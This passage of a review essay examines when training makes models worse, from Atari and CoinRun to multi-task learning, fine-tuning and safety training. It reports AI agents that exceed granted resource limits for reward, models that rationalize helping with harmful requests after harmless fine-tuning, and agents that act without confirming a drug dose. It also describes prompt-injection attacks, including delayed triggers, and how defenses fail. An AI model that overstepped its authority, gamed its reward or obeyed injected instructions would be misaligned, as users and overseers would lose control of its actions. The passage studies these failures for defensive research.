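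Reversals also appear in experiments that weren't designed to produce them. In *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a network to imitate expert players of 13 Atari games, then used it as the starting point for learning seven other games. This pretraining sped up learning in three of the seven, including Breakout, which resembles one of the practiced games. In Robotank, where the player controls a tank turret, two pretrained versions scored 23.0 and 23.3 after 10 million frames, while a network with random initial parameters scored 34.0.

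The pretrained networks were ahead in Robotank at 3 million frames and behind from 5 million onward, so an experiment that stopped at 3 million would have shown a benefit. They had also received more training in total, and would probably have trailed by more against a baseline with equal compute that spent the extra frames on Robotank. Parisotto and colleagues say only that pretraining "seems to slow down learning", and suggest that Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set, may be too different from the others. Their results come from one network per starting point, and the scores fluctuate between evaluations.

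*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) provides much stronger evidence, from a simulated robot arm in the Meta-World benchmark. An agent that starts with random parameters readily learns to push an object past a wall within 3 million steps. An agent that has first learned to sweep an object into a hole fails completely at the pushing task, under both learning algorithms tested. But that agent does much better when it goes on to a third task, closing a window.

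A common explanation for such failures is loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves a network less able to learn anything new. Ahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their result. A network that had lost its general ability to learn should also have struggled with the window task. Of four standard warning signs, two suggested a loss of plasticity during the pushing task (many inactive neurons and less varied internal features), but the other two were evidence against it. With any of four published remedies, each aimed at one of these signs, the network still succeeded at pushing far less often than a fresh network.

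In 780 runs covering 39 pairs of tasks and two algorithms, the harm depended on which tasks were paired, their order and the algorithm. With one algorithm, for example, earlier training on other tasks harmed performance on pushing tasks, but training on pushing tasks did little harm to the tasks that followed.

The proposed remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two networks. One learns each new task from scratch and is reset to random parameters before the next. The other learns the new task by imitating the first network, without practicing in the environment itself, and stored examples from earlier tasks keep it from forgetting them. Averaged over a difficult sequence, earlier tasks had the following effect on success at a new one, in percentage points:

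| Method | First algorithm (SAC) | Second algorithm (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training of one network | −50.0 | −62.4 |
| Continued training with imitation of old behavior | −51.3 | −60.8 |
| Reset & Distill | −4.1 | +2.5 |

Imitating old behavior nearly eliminated forgetting but did not help the network learn new tasks, so forgetting and difficulty learning new tasks are separate problems. Resetting the network solves the second problem by preventing transfer from earlier tasks, including any that might have helped. Even partial transfer can do harm. When Ahn and colleagues reset the learning network but let it use features from the network that stored the old tasks, it again had trouble learning to push.

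### The CoinRun agent

The best-known failure of reinforcement learning in a new environment probably isn't a sign reversal. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill at running and jumping but used it to pursue the wrong goal.

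A sign reversal would require the trained agent to collect fewer coins than an untrained one. An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random and seldom gets past the obstacles, while the trained agent picks up coins that happen to lie in its path. Training therefore probably still helped, which makes this a case of attenuation. The trained agent would look worse next to one trained with coins in random places, but that difference would reflect a poor choice of training levels and wouldn't show that training did harm.

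A real reversal would need a cue that points the wrong way, as color does in Colored MNIST. If the coin lay just to the left of the starting point, an agent that always runs right would miss it every time, while one that moved at random would sometimes reach it. The sign could also flip if the score counted damage as well as coins. If something fragile replaced the coin at the end of the level, the trained agent would reliably run into it, while an untrained agent would rarely get far enough to cause any damage.

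## What have multi-task learning and fine-tuning shown?

Training one network on several tasks at once can improve its performance on some of those tasks and reduce it on others. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, trained a network on six text-classification tasks together and compared it with a separate network for each task. Joint training raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of movie-review sentences rose from 82.3% to 90.8%, but accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

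### Why shared parameters can help or harm

In Wu and colleagues' networks, a shared module reduces each input to r numbers, and a small output module for each task turns those numbers into an answer. A simple linear task needs only one number. If r is at least as large as the number of tasks, each task can have its own number, and the tasks neither help nor harm each other. If r is smaller, some tasks must share a number. A task with little data can then benefit from the others' data, but the shared number has to be a compromise where the tasks need different things. The joint network for the six text tasks worked best with a shared size of 100, while the best separate networks had a combined size of 1,205.

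Two tasks can interfere even if they follow nearly the same rule. Wu and colleagues simulated a source task and a target task whose rules had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. The source data helped when the inputs of both tasks varied mainly in the same directions. When the inputs varied in different directions, the source data harmed the target task until there was much more of it. A shared module learns most about the directions in which its inputs vary, and in the second case the source inputs varied mainly in directions that did not matter for the target.

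### A threshold between help and harm

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, worked out exactly how similar two tasks must be in a simple model. Each input a is a list of p random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the right answer is

y = φ(a · ξ)

where φ is a fixed function and ξ is a list of weights with length 1. The source task has weights ξ_s and the target task ξ_t. Their similarity is ρ = ξ_s · ξ_t, which is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones. The learner first fits a linear rule to the source data by least squares. It then copies some or all of the resulting weights and fits the rest to the target data.

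Let α_s and α_t be the number of source and target examples divided by p. For a standard normal number z, let c be the average of z φ(z), and let σ² be the average of φ(z)² minus c². Here c is the slope of the best straight-line approximation to φ, and σ² is the squared error that this line leaves. Copying source weights helps if and only if

ρ > 1 − (σ² / 2c²) × (1/(α_t − 1) − 1/(α_s − 1))

The threshold is the value of ρ at which two learners have the same total error. A learner that copies all the source weights has an error of 2c²(1 − ρ) because the tasks differ, plus σ²/(α_s − 1) because the source data are limited. A learner that uses only target data has an error of σ²/(α_t − 1). Both also have the unavoidable error σ².

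Suppose φ(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so that c = ½ and σ² = ¼. Suppose also that the source task has four examples per input dimension and that the two tasks have a similarity of 0.8. The formulas then give these values:

| Target examples per dimension | Similarity needed for copying to help | Error with target data only | Error with copied source weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
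| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The same source training helps when the target task has two examples per dimension and hurts when it has three. The effect reverses because the baseline improves, as it did in the experiment with product pictures and photographs, while the copied weights get no worse. Once the target task has as much data as the source, copying weights can't help, however similar the tasks are.

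The proof assumes squared error, no penalty on large weights, more examples than dimensions in both tasks, and a very large number of dimensions. In simulations with other loss functions and a small penalty, Dhifallah and Lu still found that transfer switched abruptly from harmful to helpful. When the tasks were moderately similar, pulling the target weights towards the source weights worked better than either copying them or ignoring the source. When the tasks had almost nothing in common, ignoring the source was best.

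The value of the threshold depends on the model. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) derives thresholds for networks that learn one task and then another. If the first task has far more data than the second, negative transfer appears when their similarity is below ½. Below a lower threshold, it appears regardless of how much data each task has. Neither result applies directly to a language model, because no one knows the true weights behind two real tasks.

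### Projecting out the conflict

If harm comes from conflicting gradients, an obvious remedy is to remove the conflict before each step. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proposes a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients":

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Compare task A's gradient with task B's. If their inner product is zero or positive, leave A's gradient alone.
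3. If the inner product is negative, remove the part of A's gradient that points against B's: g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B.
4. Repeat this for A against every other task, in random order, and then do the same for each of the other tasks.
5. Add up the modified gradients and take a step against the sum.

The gradients from the earlier example, g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1), have an inner product of −5. Step 3 turns them into (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1.5), which add up to (0.5, 3.5). With a step size of 0.01, the PCGrad step lowers A's loss by about 0.05 and B's by about 0.025. A plain step against the sum of the original gradients, (1, 2), also lowers A's loss by about 0.05 but leaves B's unchanged.

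The PCGrad step also equals 1.5 g_A + 2 g_B, so plain training with weights of 1.5 and 2 on the two tasks would have produced the same step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks. The weights change from step to step and, with more than two tasks, depend partly on the random order of the projections. This raises the question of whether well-chosen fixed weights would do just as well.

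In the first results, PCGrad learned all ten robot-arm tasks in a set from Meta-World, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of them. Kurin and colleagues then improved ordinary training with standard techniques, such as a larger store of past attempts and better scaling of rewards, and the difference was no longer significant. With 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. One PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for ordinary training. Kurin and colleagues don't rule out that ordinary training does worse in settings they didn't test.

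*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested fixed task weights on models trained to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French training examples from 10% to 90%. The results form a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. PCGrad and four similar methods only reached points on this curve, and in most runs the weights they assigned to the tasks barely changed. When Romanian, with far less data, replaced Chinese, one fixed mix did better on both languages than any of the five methods.

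Xin and colleagues also suggest why earlier comparisons looked better. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates made the best result vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore seem better than the baseline because its developers happened to tune it better. A larger model, by contrast, improved the whole trade-off curve while slowing training by a similar amount.

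More recent evidence casts doubt on whether reducing gradient conflict helps. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained small networks both to answer questions about colored grids and to produce grids from descriptions. In 63 runs, conflict early in training was only weakly related to final average accuracy on the two tasks (rank correlation −0.20, 95% interval −0.46 to 0.08). Suppressing the conflict by increasing amounts, with everything else kept the same, didn't improve the trade-off. PCGrad scored 0.820 and plain joint training 0.814. But five of the seven training methods learned to produce grids almost perfectly, so the experiment shows little about tasks that compete more strongly.

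PCGrad may also have had little conflict to remove, since the average cosine similarity of the two gradients was close to zero. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of larger models that both interpret and generate images, explains that in this case PCGrad reduces to adding the gradients. If one gradient is much larger, it still dominates the sum.

Gradients can conflict strongly in parts of a network even when the conflicts average out over the whole, as they did between mathematics and question answering in Ding and colleagues' experiment. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore applied PCGrad and two related methods separately to blocks of parameters while fine-tuning four language models on eight languages. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on language-balanced batches, the three methods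 raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points in those languages and by 0.9 to 2.7 points in five others. This is the best recent evidence for such methods, but the study didn't compare them with a range of fixed language weights. In translation, such methods failed to show an advantage in that comparison.

PCGrad requires the gradient of the task it protects, and reweighting requires that task's data, so neither can directly protect a task from sign reversal if the developer left it out of training.

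### Fine-tuning and distorted features

Fine-tuning raises the same problem for inputs that the new training data don't cover. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared two ways to adapt a pretrained image network. Full fine-tuning changes all the network's parameters, while linear probing changes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. On average over ten data sets, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on images like those in training, but about 7 points less accurate on shifted ones, such as sketches instead of photographs.

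Their explanation is that full fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. The argument concerns two-layer linear networks, and a smaller version shows how it works. Let the network's prediction be

v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the features. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has set both features to 1, so the right head is v = 1. In the new training data, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In the shifted data, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The right answer is 1 in both cases.

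Linear probing keeps the features fixed and finds v = 1, which is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. It doesn't change b₂, because the gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero throughout training. If the steps are small, v² − b₁² stays constant, so the result depends on where the head starts:

| Head at the start | Head after full fine-tuning | b₁ after full fine-tuning | Prediction on training data | Prediction on shifted data |
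|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

With a poor starting head, the training error disappears, but the head now fits the altered feature b₁ and no longer fits b₂. Kumar and colleagues expect this harm when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Changing features that are already poor does less harm.

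The middle row also shows the remedy, in which the developer first trains only the head and then continues with full fine-tuning. In the small example, the second stage starts from a perfect solution and changes nothing. In the experiments, the two-stage method was about 1 point more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar images and about 10 points more accurate on shifted ones.

The effects of +2 and −7 points compare full fine-tuning with a rival method. Full fine-tuning did better than that method on familiar images and worse on shifted ones, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between the two. The effects don't show that full fine-tuning made the pretrained network worse, because that network had no trained head for these categories and couldn't have classified the images beforehand.

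### Language models that get better at mathematics

A pretrained language model can usually attempt a new task without further training, so researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 conversations and 630 worked solutions to reasoning problems, translated into eight languages. The table gives scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning in those languages. The last column also includes tests of science and general knowledge.

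| Model | Mathematics | Reading comprehension | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.0 → 18.3 | 51.8 → 53.5 | 38.8 → 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.2 → 20.3 | 59.1 → 53.1 | 43.5 → 44.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 39.4 → 43.4 | 75.5 → 69.8 | 63.4 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 44.5 → 46.8 | 81.8 → 75.3 | 68.4 → 67.6 |

All four models improved at mathematics, but three got worse at reading comprehension. The fourth, which improved at both, had started with the lowest scores. In the five languages outside the training data, all four models again improved at mathematics and the same three got worse at reading comprehension, so the sign of the change depended on the task rather than the language.

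The methods for resolving conflicts between languages recovered part of the loss in reading comprehension, but all three models stayed below their original scores. One would expect this if the harm came from the content of the training examples, because no version of the training included reading comprehension as a task to protect.

Huan and colleagues studied the transfer of mathematical skill more broadly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, from 2025. They evaluated more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most models with large gains in mathematics didn't carry them over to other domains. Their transferability index divides the average relative gain in another group of tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

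transferability index = 100 × (relative gain in other tasks) / (relative gain in mathematics)

If performance on mathematics has improved, a negative index means that performance on the other tasks has fallen below the original model's, which is a sign reversal. An index between 0 and 100 means attenuation.

The size of the index is harder to interpret than its sign because it depends on how much mathematics improved. If the other tasks decline by 10%, the index is −25 when mathematics improves by 40%, but −200 when it improves by 5%. The index is also positive when mathematics and the other tasks both decline, so a reader has to check the gain in mathematics first.

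Huan and colleagues then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce written solutions, often damaged its general abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics, and the gains carried over well to other domains. Supervised fine-tuning also caused larger changes in the model's internal features and in the words it tended to produce.

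The two models differed in the source of their training text as well as in learning method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The supervised model imitated another model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model trained on its own attempts. Imitating solutions in an unfamiliar style may change a model more than learning the mathematics requires.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the mathematics score in Ding and colleagues' experiment and the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger agent. Neither experiment included supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks, so they don't show which method does more harm.

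### Harm to safety from harmless data

Training can also cause damage that tests of ability would miss. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Yong and Bach found that models complied more often with harmful requests after training on harmless mathematics or programming problems. The models often recognized that a request was harmful but then came up with a reason to help anyway. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this. Unlike in emergent misalignment, the training data contained no bad behavior to imitate.

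This is a side effect, not a strict sign reversal, because solving problems and refusing harmful requests are scored separately. Mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so the training produced no gain in refusal that could have reversed.

Yong and Bach found that adding a small amount of safety data, in which the model reasons about a harmful request and declines it, was enough to keep models refusing such requests. These examples make refusal one of the training tasks, so the updates also optimize for it.

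Models built specifically for safety can become less safe in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another AI system. They fine-tuned these models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and responses, and tested them on only 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian refused 17 of the prompts before this training and none afterwards, while WildGuard refused 7 before and 1 afterwards.

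All of Granite Guardian's responses to the harmful requests were ambiguous, neither refusing nor providing harmful content, so it had stopped working as a guard. Hossain and colleagues restored refusals to 75% by training the original version again with an added penalty for changing the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The penalty becomes stronger when its gradient conflicts with the new task's gradient.

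A developer can also look for the training examples that make the model less safe. *GradShield* (2026) describes a filter that scores each example before fine-tuning. The score is the inner product of the update from that example and the gradient of a safety measure on a separate set of prompts, so it estimates how one step on the example would change safety. The developer then removes the examples most likely to weaken safety. Scoring takes about as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning over the data. The filter can catch examples that look harmless to a person, but it relies on the one-step approximation, which becomes less accurate as training continues.

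## Has safety training made models less safe in a new setting?

The most direct report of such a reversal concerns training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao tested small models trained this way. On a set of difficult attacks, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters refused 82.7% before the training and 37.4% or 26.7% after it, depending on the training method. Much of this drop may come from how Li and Zhao selected the attacks.

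### Training against prompt injection

Li and Zhao tested three defenses. StruQ separates instructions from outside material with special markers and fine-tunes the model to respect the boundary. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that obeys a hidden instruction and one that doesn't, to make the safe response more likely. Meta SecAlign, released by Meta, adds a separate message role called "input" for untrusted text. Li and Zhao report that such defenses reject more than 90% of attacks in single-turn tests, where the model responds only once, and wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests.

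The harder set has 289 attacks, many of which disguise a harmful request or give an innocent-sounding reason for it. It also has 61 harmless technical texts that contain words common in attacks, such as "override".

| Model | Attacks refused | Effect of the defense | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 82.7% | | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 37.4% | −45.3 | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 26.7% | −56.0 | 24.6% |
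| Mistral, base | 12.8% | | 0.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 18.0% | +5.2 | 54.5% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 6.6% | −6.2 | 36.1% |

The large drops occur only with Llama 3. Mistral refused few of these attacks to begin with, and StruQ raised its rate slightly.

Li and Zhao attribute the failures to shortcuts. Attacks in the training data often contain the same words, so a model can learn to react to those words and miss an attack that avoids them. The results on harmless texts fit this account. StruQ made Llama 3 refuse about 70% of them, regardless of subject. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused 1 of 30 texts on general topics but 14 of 31 on computer security.

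### The choice of test attacks

Li and Zhao drew the set from an earlier run in which six models answered 1,000 prompts. They included 160 attacks because base models had refused them but defended models had complied, and the other 129 because they had got past several defended models. They describe the set as a stress test for identifying kinds of failure, not for estimating how well a defense works overall.

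Selecting attacks this way can produce a reversal even if training has no effect on average. Suppose models A and B each refuse 80% of 1,000 attacks and make their mistakes independently. A then refuses 160 attacks that B accepts, and B refuses 160 that A accepts. If a test contains only the attacks that A refused and B accepted, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, although they are equally safe. To measure the real effect, we would also need the number of attacks that the base model accepted and the defended model refused. Li and Zhao don't report this number, whereas Huang and colleagues counted changes in both directions for their robot.

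The selection also helps explain why the two model families differ. Mistral's base model refused only 37 of the 289 attacks, so at least 123 of the 160 selected attacks must be in the set because a Llama model refused them. The harmless texts have the same problem, since Li and Zhao picked ones that base models handled and defended models refused.

Without the selection, the size of Llama 3's drop would depend on how many attacks they started with. In a related experiment, they used 1,000 prompts, 500 of which were attacks. If the same was true here, SecAlign refused 77 of the 289 selected attacks and at most the other 211, or 57.6% in total. The base model refused 239 of the selected attacks, so it would have done worse overall only if it had refused fewer than 49 of the other 211. With 500 attacks, a real drop is therefore likely. But the paper's abstract reports 1,000 adversarial prompts.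 With that many, SecAlign could have refused up to 78.8%, and there might be no reversal.

One comparison avoids the selection. In the experiment with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, the base model of Llama 3.1 refused 79.6% of attacks and Meta SecAlign refused 68.0%. That drop of 11.6 points is too large to be chance. (The figures can't come from the smaller set, because the refusal rates for harmless text are 0.6% and 0.2%, and one refusal among 61 texts would be 1.6%.)

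However, the attacks in this comparison arrived as messages from the user, whom Meta SecAlign trains the model to obey. When Li and Zhao put the attacks in the "input" role, the role Meta designed the defense for, the model refused 79.6% of them, the same rate as the base model. The comparison is therefore evidence that training a model to distrust outside text can make it less cautious about harmful requests from its user. This is closer to a side effect than a strict sign reversal.

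The score has a similar problem because it counts only refusals. A model that ignored a hidden instruction and continued with the user's task would get no credit, although that is what a defense against prompt injection should achieve.

### Finished tasks and correct answers

Li and Zhao also ran the models on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for office work, banking, travel and messaging. With StruQ, Llama 3 produced a valid first action in only 22.7% of the tasks but completed 80.4%. The software lets a model try again after an invalid action, but that could explain only part of the gap. The model completed 41.2% of the tasks in one or two steps, so in at least 18.5% it finished within two steps despite an invalid first action and could not have made a successful tool call before its final answer.

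Completed tasks and timeouts also add up to 100% for every model, which would mean that no model ever finished with a wrong answer. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with a correct result, but their figures make more sense if "completed" covers every task the model declared finished.

Results from other papers support the same conclusion. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), the base model of Llama 3.1 completed 2 of 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and Meta SecAlign did no better. Li and Zhao report a completion rate of 85.6% for Meta SecAlign. The two experiments used different software to connect the model to its tools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *ReasAlign* (2026) also found that this model completed relatively few of the tasks, with or without a defense.

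The failures at the first step are better evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone judges the final answer. SecAlign made both models refuse to act in 46% to 47% of tasks before they had read any outside text, compared with 0% to 1% for the base models. When asked to find a quarterly report, for example, Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. With StruQ, about 70% of first actions were malformed. Meta SecAlign largely avoided this side effect, producing a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks.

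### Other tests of the same defenses

A direct test for a reversal compares how often hidden instructions succeed against an agent with and without the defense. *SecOPD* (2026), *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) and *Heads of Security* (2026) make this comparison for SecAlign or Meta SecAlign. *ReasAlign* trains a larger model to reason about possible attacks.

| Source | Defense | Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it |
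|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecOPD* | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 26.7% | 5.5% |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | AgentDojo | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| *ReasAlign* | ReasAlign, 14 billion parameters | AgentDojo | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| *Heads of Security* | SecAlign | InjecAgent, basic attacks | 16% | 5% |
| *Heads of Security* | SecAlign | InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 26% | 3% |

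The defense helped in every case, so none of these results is a reversal. Part of the benefit could come from lost ability, because an agent that can't use its tools can't carry out an attack. In *DefenseComposer*, no attack succeeded even against the undefended model, which could hardly complete any task. *Heads of Security* counted 921 invalid outputs from SecAlign across several versions of the InjecAgent test and 203 from the undefended model, and an invalid output can't count as a successful attack. Lost ability doesn't explain the *SecOPD* result, though, because Meta SecAlign kept a usefulness score of 92.8% on AgentDojo.

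Meta SecAlign's benefit shrank against stronger attacks. On a single-turn test in *SecOPD*, it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. Against the strongest attacker, which adapts its attempts to the defense, it lowered the rate only from 97.9% to 94.0%.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* describes a different gap, in which hidden instructions tell the agent to wait for a later event in the conversation. Meta SecAlign blocked every such attack when the agent first read the text, but 11.8% succeeded later, when an ordinary user message triggered them. By then the instruction was part of the conversation's history rather than incoming outside text. Further training on attacks of this kind lowered the rate only to 9.6%.

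### Authority that the model can't see

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) use their results to argue more broadly that safety training can have negative marginal value, meaning that it can leave an agent less safe than its base model. They reason that a model can learn to recognize a toxic message because the harm is in its content. Deleting an account, however, is harmful if the user didn't authorize it, and the command looks the same either way.

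Let A be the authority that the user has granted, and auth(a) the authority that an action a exercises. An action is aligned, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

- Competence: a accomplishes what the user intends.
- Restraint: auth(a) ⊆ A, so the action stays within the granted authority.
- Resistance: a doesn't follow a malicious request or an injected instruction.

A test that records only whether the model refused or complied can't detect a failure of restraint. An agent that needs access to one folder, for example, may use a tool limited to that folder or one that opens the whole account. The test would record both as compliance, even though the second tool exceeds the access the user granted.

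The argument about missing information is sound. If two situations give the model exactly the same text, but the user has authorized a deletion in only one of them, the model can't tell them apart, so no training can make it act correctly in both. This limits how much training can help, but it doesn't show that training does harm. As evidence of harm, Li and Zhao cite their earlier experiments, in which a defended Llama 3 carried out 78% of harmful requests that came with an innocent-sounding reason, while the base model carried out 22%. Both figures come from the selected attacks.

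The argument also no longer applies once the model has the information. A developer can state in the prompt what the user has authorized, and the software that runs an agent knows which text came from a tool. Li and Zhao object that marking text as untrusted requires someone to identify the attacks beforehand, but Meta SecAlign's "input" role marks where text came from, which doesn't require knowing whether it is malicious. The objection is stronger when sources are mixed, as when a user uploads a file that someone else wrote.

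When Li and Zhao marked all tool outputs as "input", Meta SecAlign finished 89.7% of the AgentDojo tasks and never refused or gave a warning, although about a quarter of the tasks contained attack-like phrases. They take this as a sign that the defense did nothing. But they didn't count how often the model obeyed the phrases, and the results would look the same if it had correctly ignored them.

Better training data are another possible reply. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the main earlier defenses were trained on general instructions with artificial attacks added, not on tasks in which an agent uses tools over several steps. *ToolHazard* (2026) instead trains agents in simulated tool environments. After training on three attack strategies, its model also resisted three that weren't in its training. Agent data may not be necessary, though. A defense in *SecPO* (2026)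 was trained only on ordinary instruction-following examples, and no fixed attack succeeded against it on two agent benchmarks.

Li and Zhao recommend enforcing permissions outside the model, with software that checks each action against what the user has authorized and can block it or ask a person. This is sensible even if safety training never does harm, because the check doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

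### Safety training that carried over

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, comes close to directly testing whether a model can learn to respect the authority stated in its instructions. Shen uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may make a limited number of requests to an outside service. The software lets it exceed the limit, and doing so earns more reward than any permitted strategy. Shen trains one version of the model on the task reward alone and another with a one-point penalty whenever it breaks a rule.

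On new tasks of this kind, the base model finished the job without breaking a rule in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward lowered this to 25.0%, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. When the instructions allowed more requests, the model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts and did more useful work than the base model, so it had learned more than general caution.

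Shen then tested the models on types of task they hadn't trained on. The next table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke no rule.

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Resource allocation, original tasks | 39.6% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Software repair | Resource allocation, new tasks | 37.1% | 25.8% | 37.1% |
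| Resource limits | Releases with changing evidence rules | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Resource limits | Releases with changing evidence rules and permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The penalty improved compliance in all four tests compared with training on the task reward alone. In resource allocation, however, the model trained with the penalty complied hardly more than the base model, so the penalty mostly prevented the loss of compliance that the rest of the training would have caused. In the release tasks, where the agent must renew reports and approvals when the rules change, its compliance was also well above the base model's.

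None of the four tests shows a reversal, and the one with no gain over the base model shows attenuation. However, the tests cover only one small model in artificial tasks that always state the rules, and every comparison uses a single trained model of each kind.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) asks whether safety training survives when developers later train a model to be more helpful. The experiments use ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which many ordinary requests carry a risk. In one task, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it before safety training, but asked the user to confirm the amount afterwards.

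Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using pairs of better and worse attempts. Let S stand for safety training and H for helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that persists is

persistence = (Safety(S, then H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

Plaut found an average persistence of 0.84, with values from 0.64 to 1.05 for individual models and settings. Persistence would be 0.84, for example, if the safety scores were 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both in that order. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

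This differs from Yong and Bach's finding that training on harmless problems weakened refusals. Safety in ToolEmu mostly means taking care with legitimate requests, so helpfulness training may be less likely to undo it. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The study used one training method and drew its training and test tasks from the same benchmark, so the results show that safety training can last but provide little evidence about a new environment.

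Across all the training runs, models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once didn't avoid this trade-off, although some models in the training data scored well on both.

Before any of this training, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, including four that their developers had already trained to be safe. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in larger models acting as personal assistants, with attacks succeeding in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 40.0% to 48.6% depending on the software that connected it to its tools. Malicious emails succeeded less often than malicious instruction files in one such program and more often in another. These results suggest that safety training for chat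 is not enough for agents. They can't show whether that training made agents more or less safe, because neither study tested the same models without it.

### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

An effect can also change sign between languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated conversations in groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had instructions to behave safely and ethically. Having more agents with these instructions lowered an index of harmful group behavior by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (p = .038).

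These were instructions in a prompt, so the experiment shows a reversal in the effect of prompting, not of training. The Japanese result is also much less certain than the English one. Its p-value of .038 implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about 1.5 standard deviations. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three families of models, the English improvement appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal appeared in only one model.

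In a larger experiment covering 16 languages, the instructions had the intended effect in eight. In the other eight, they made the index worse or had no effect, so we can't count all eight as reversals. Fukui suggests that the difference may reflect how readily a culture accepts unequal power, but the correlation was uncertain (r = 0.47, p = .064).

### A conjecture about misuse guardrails

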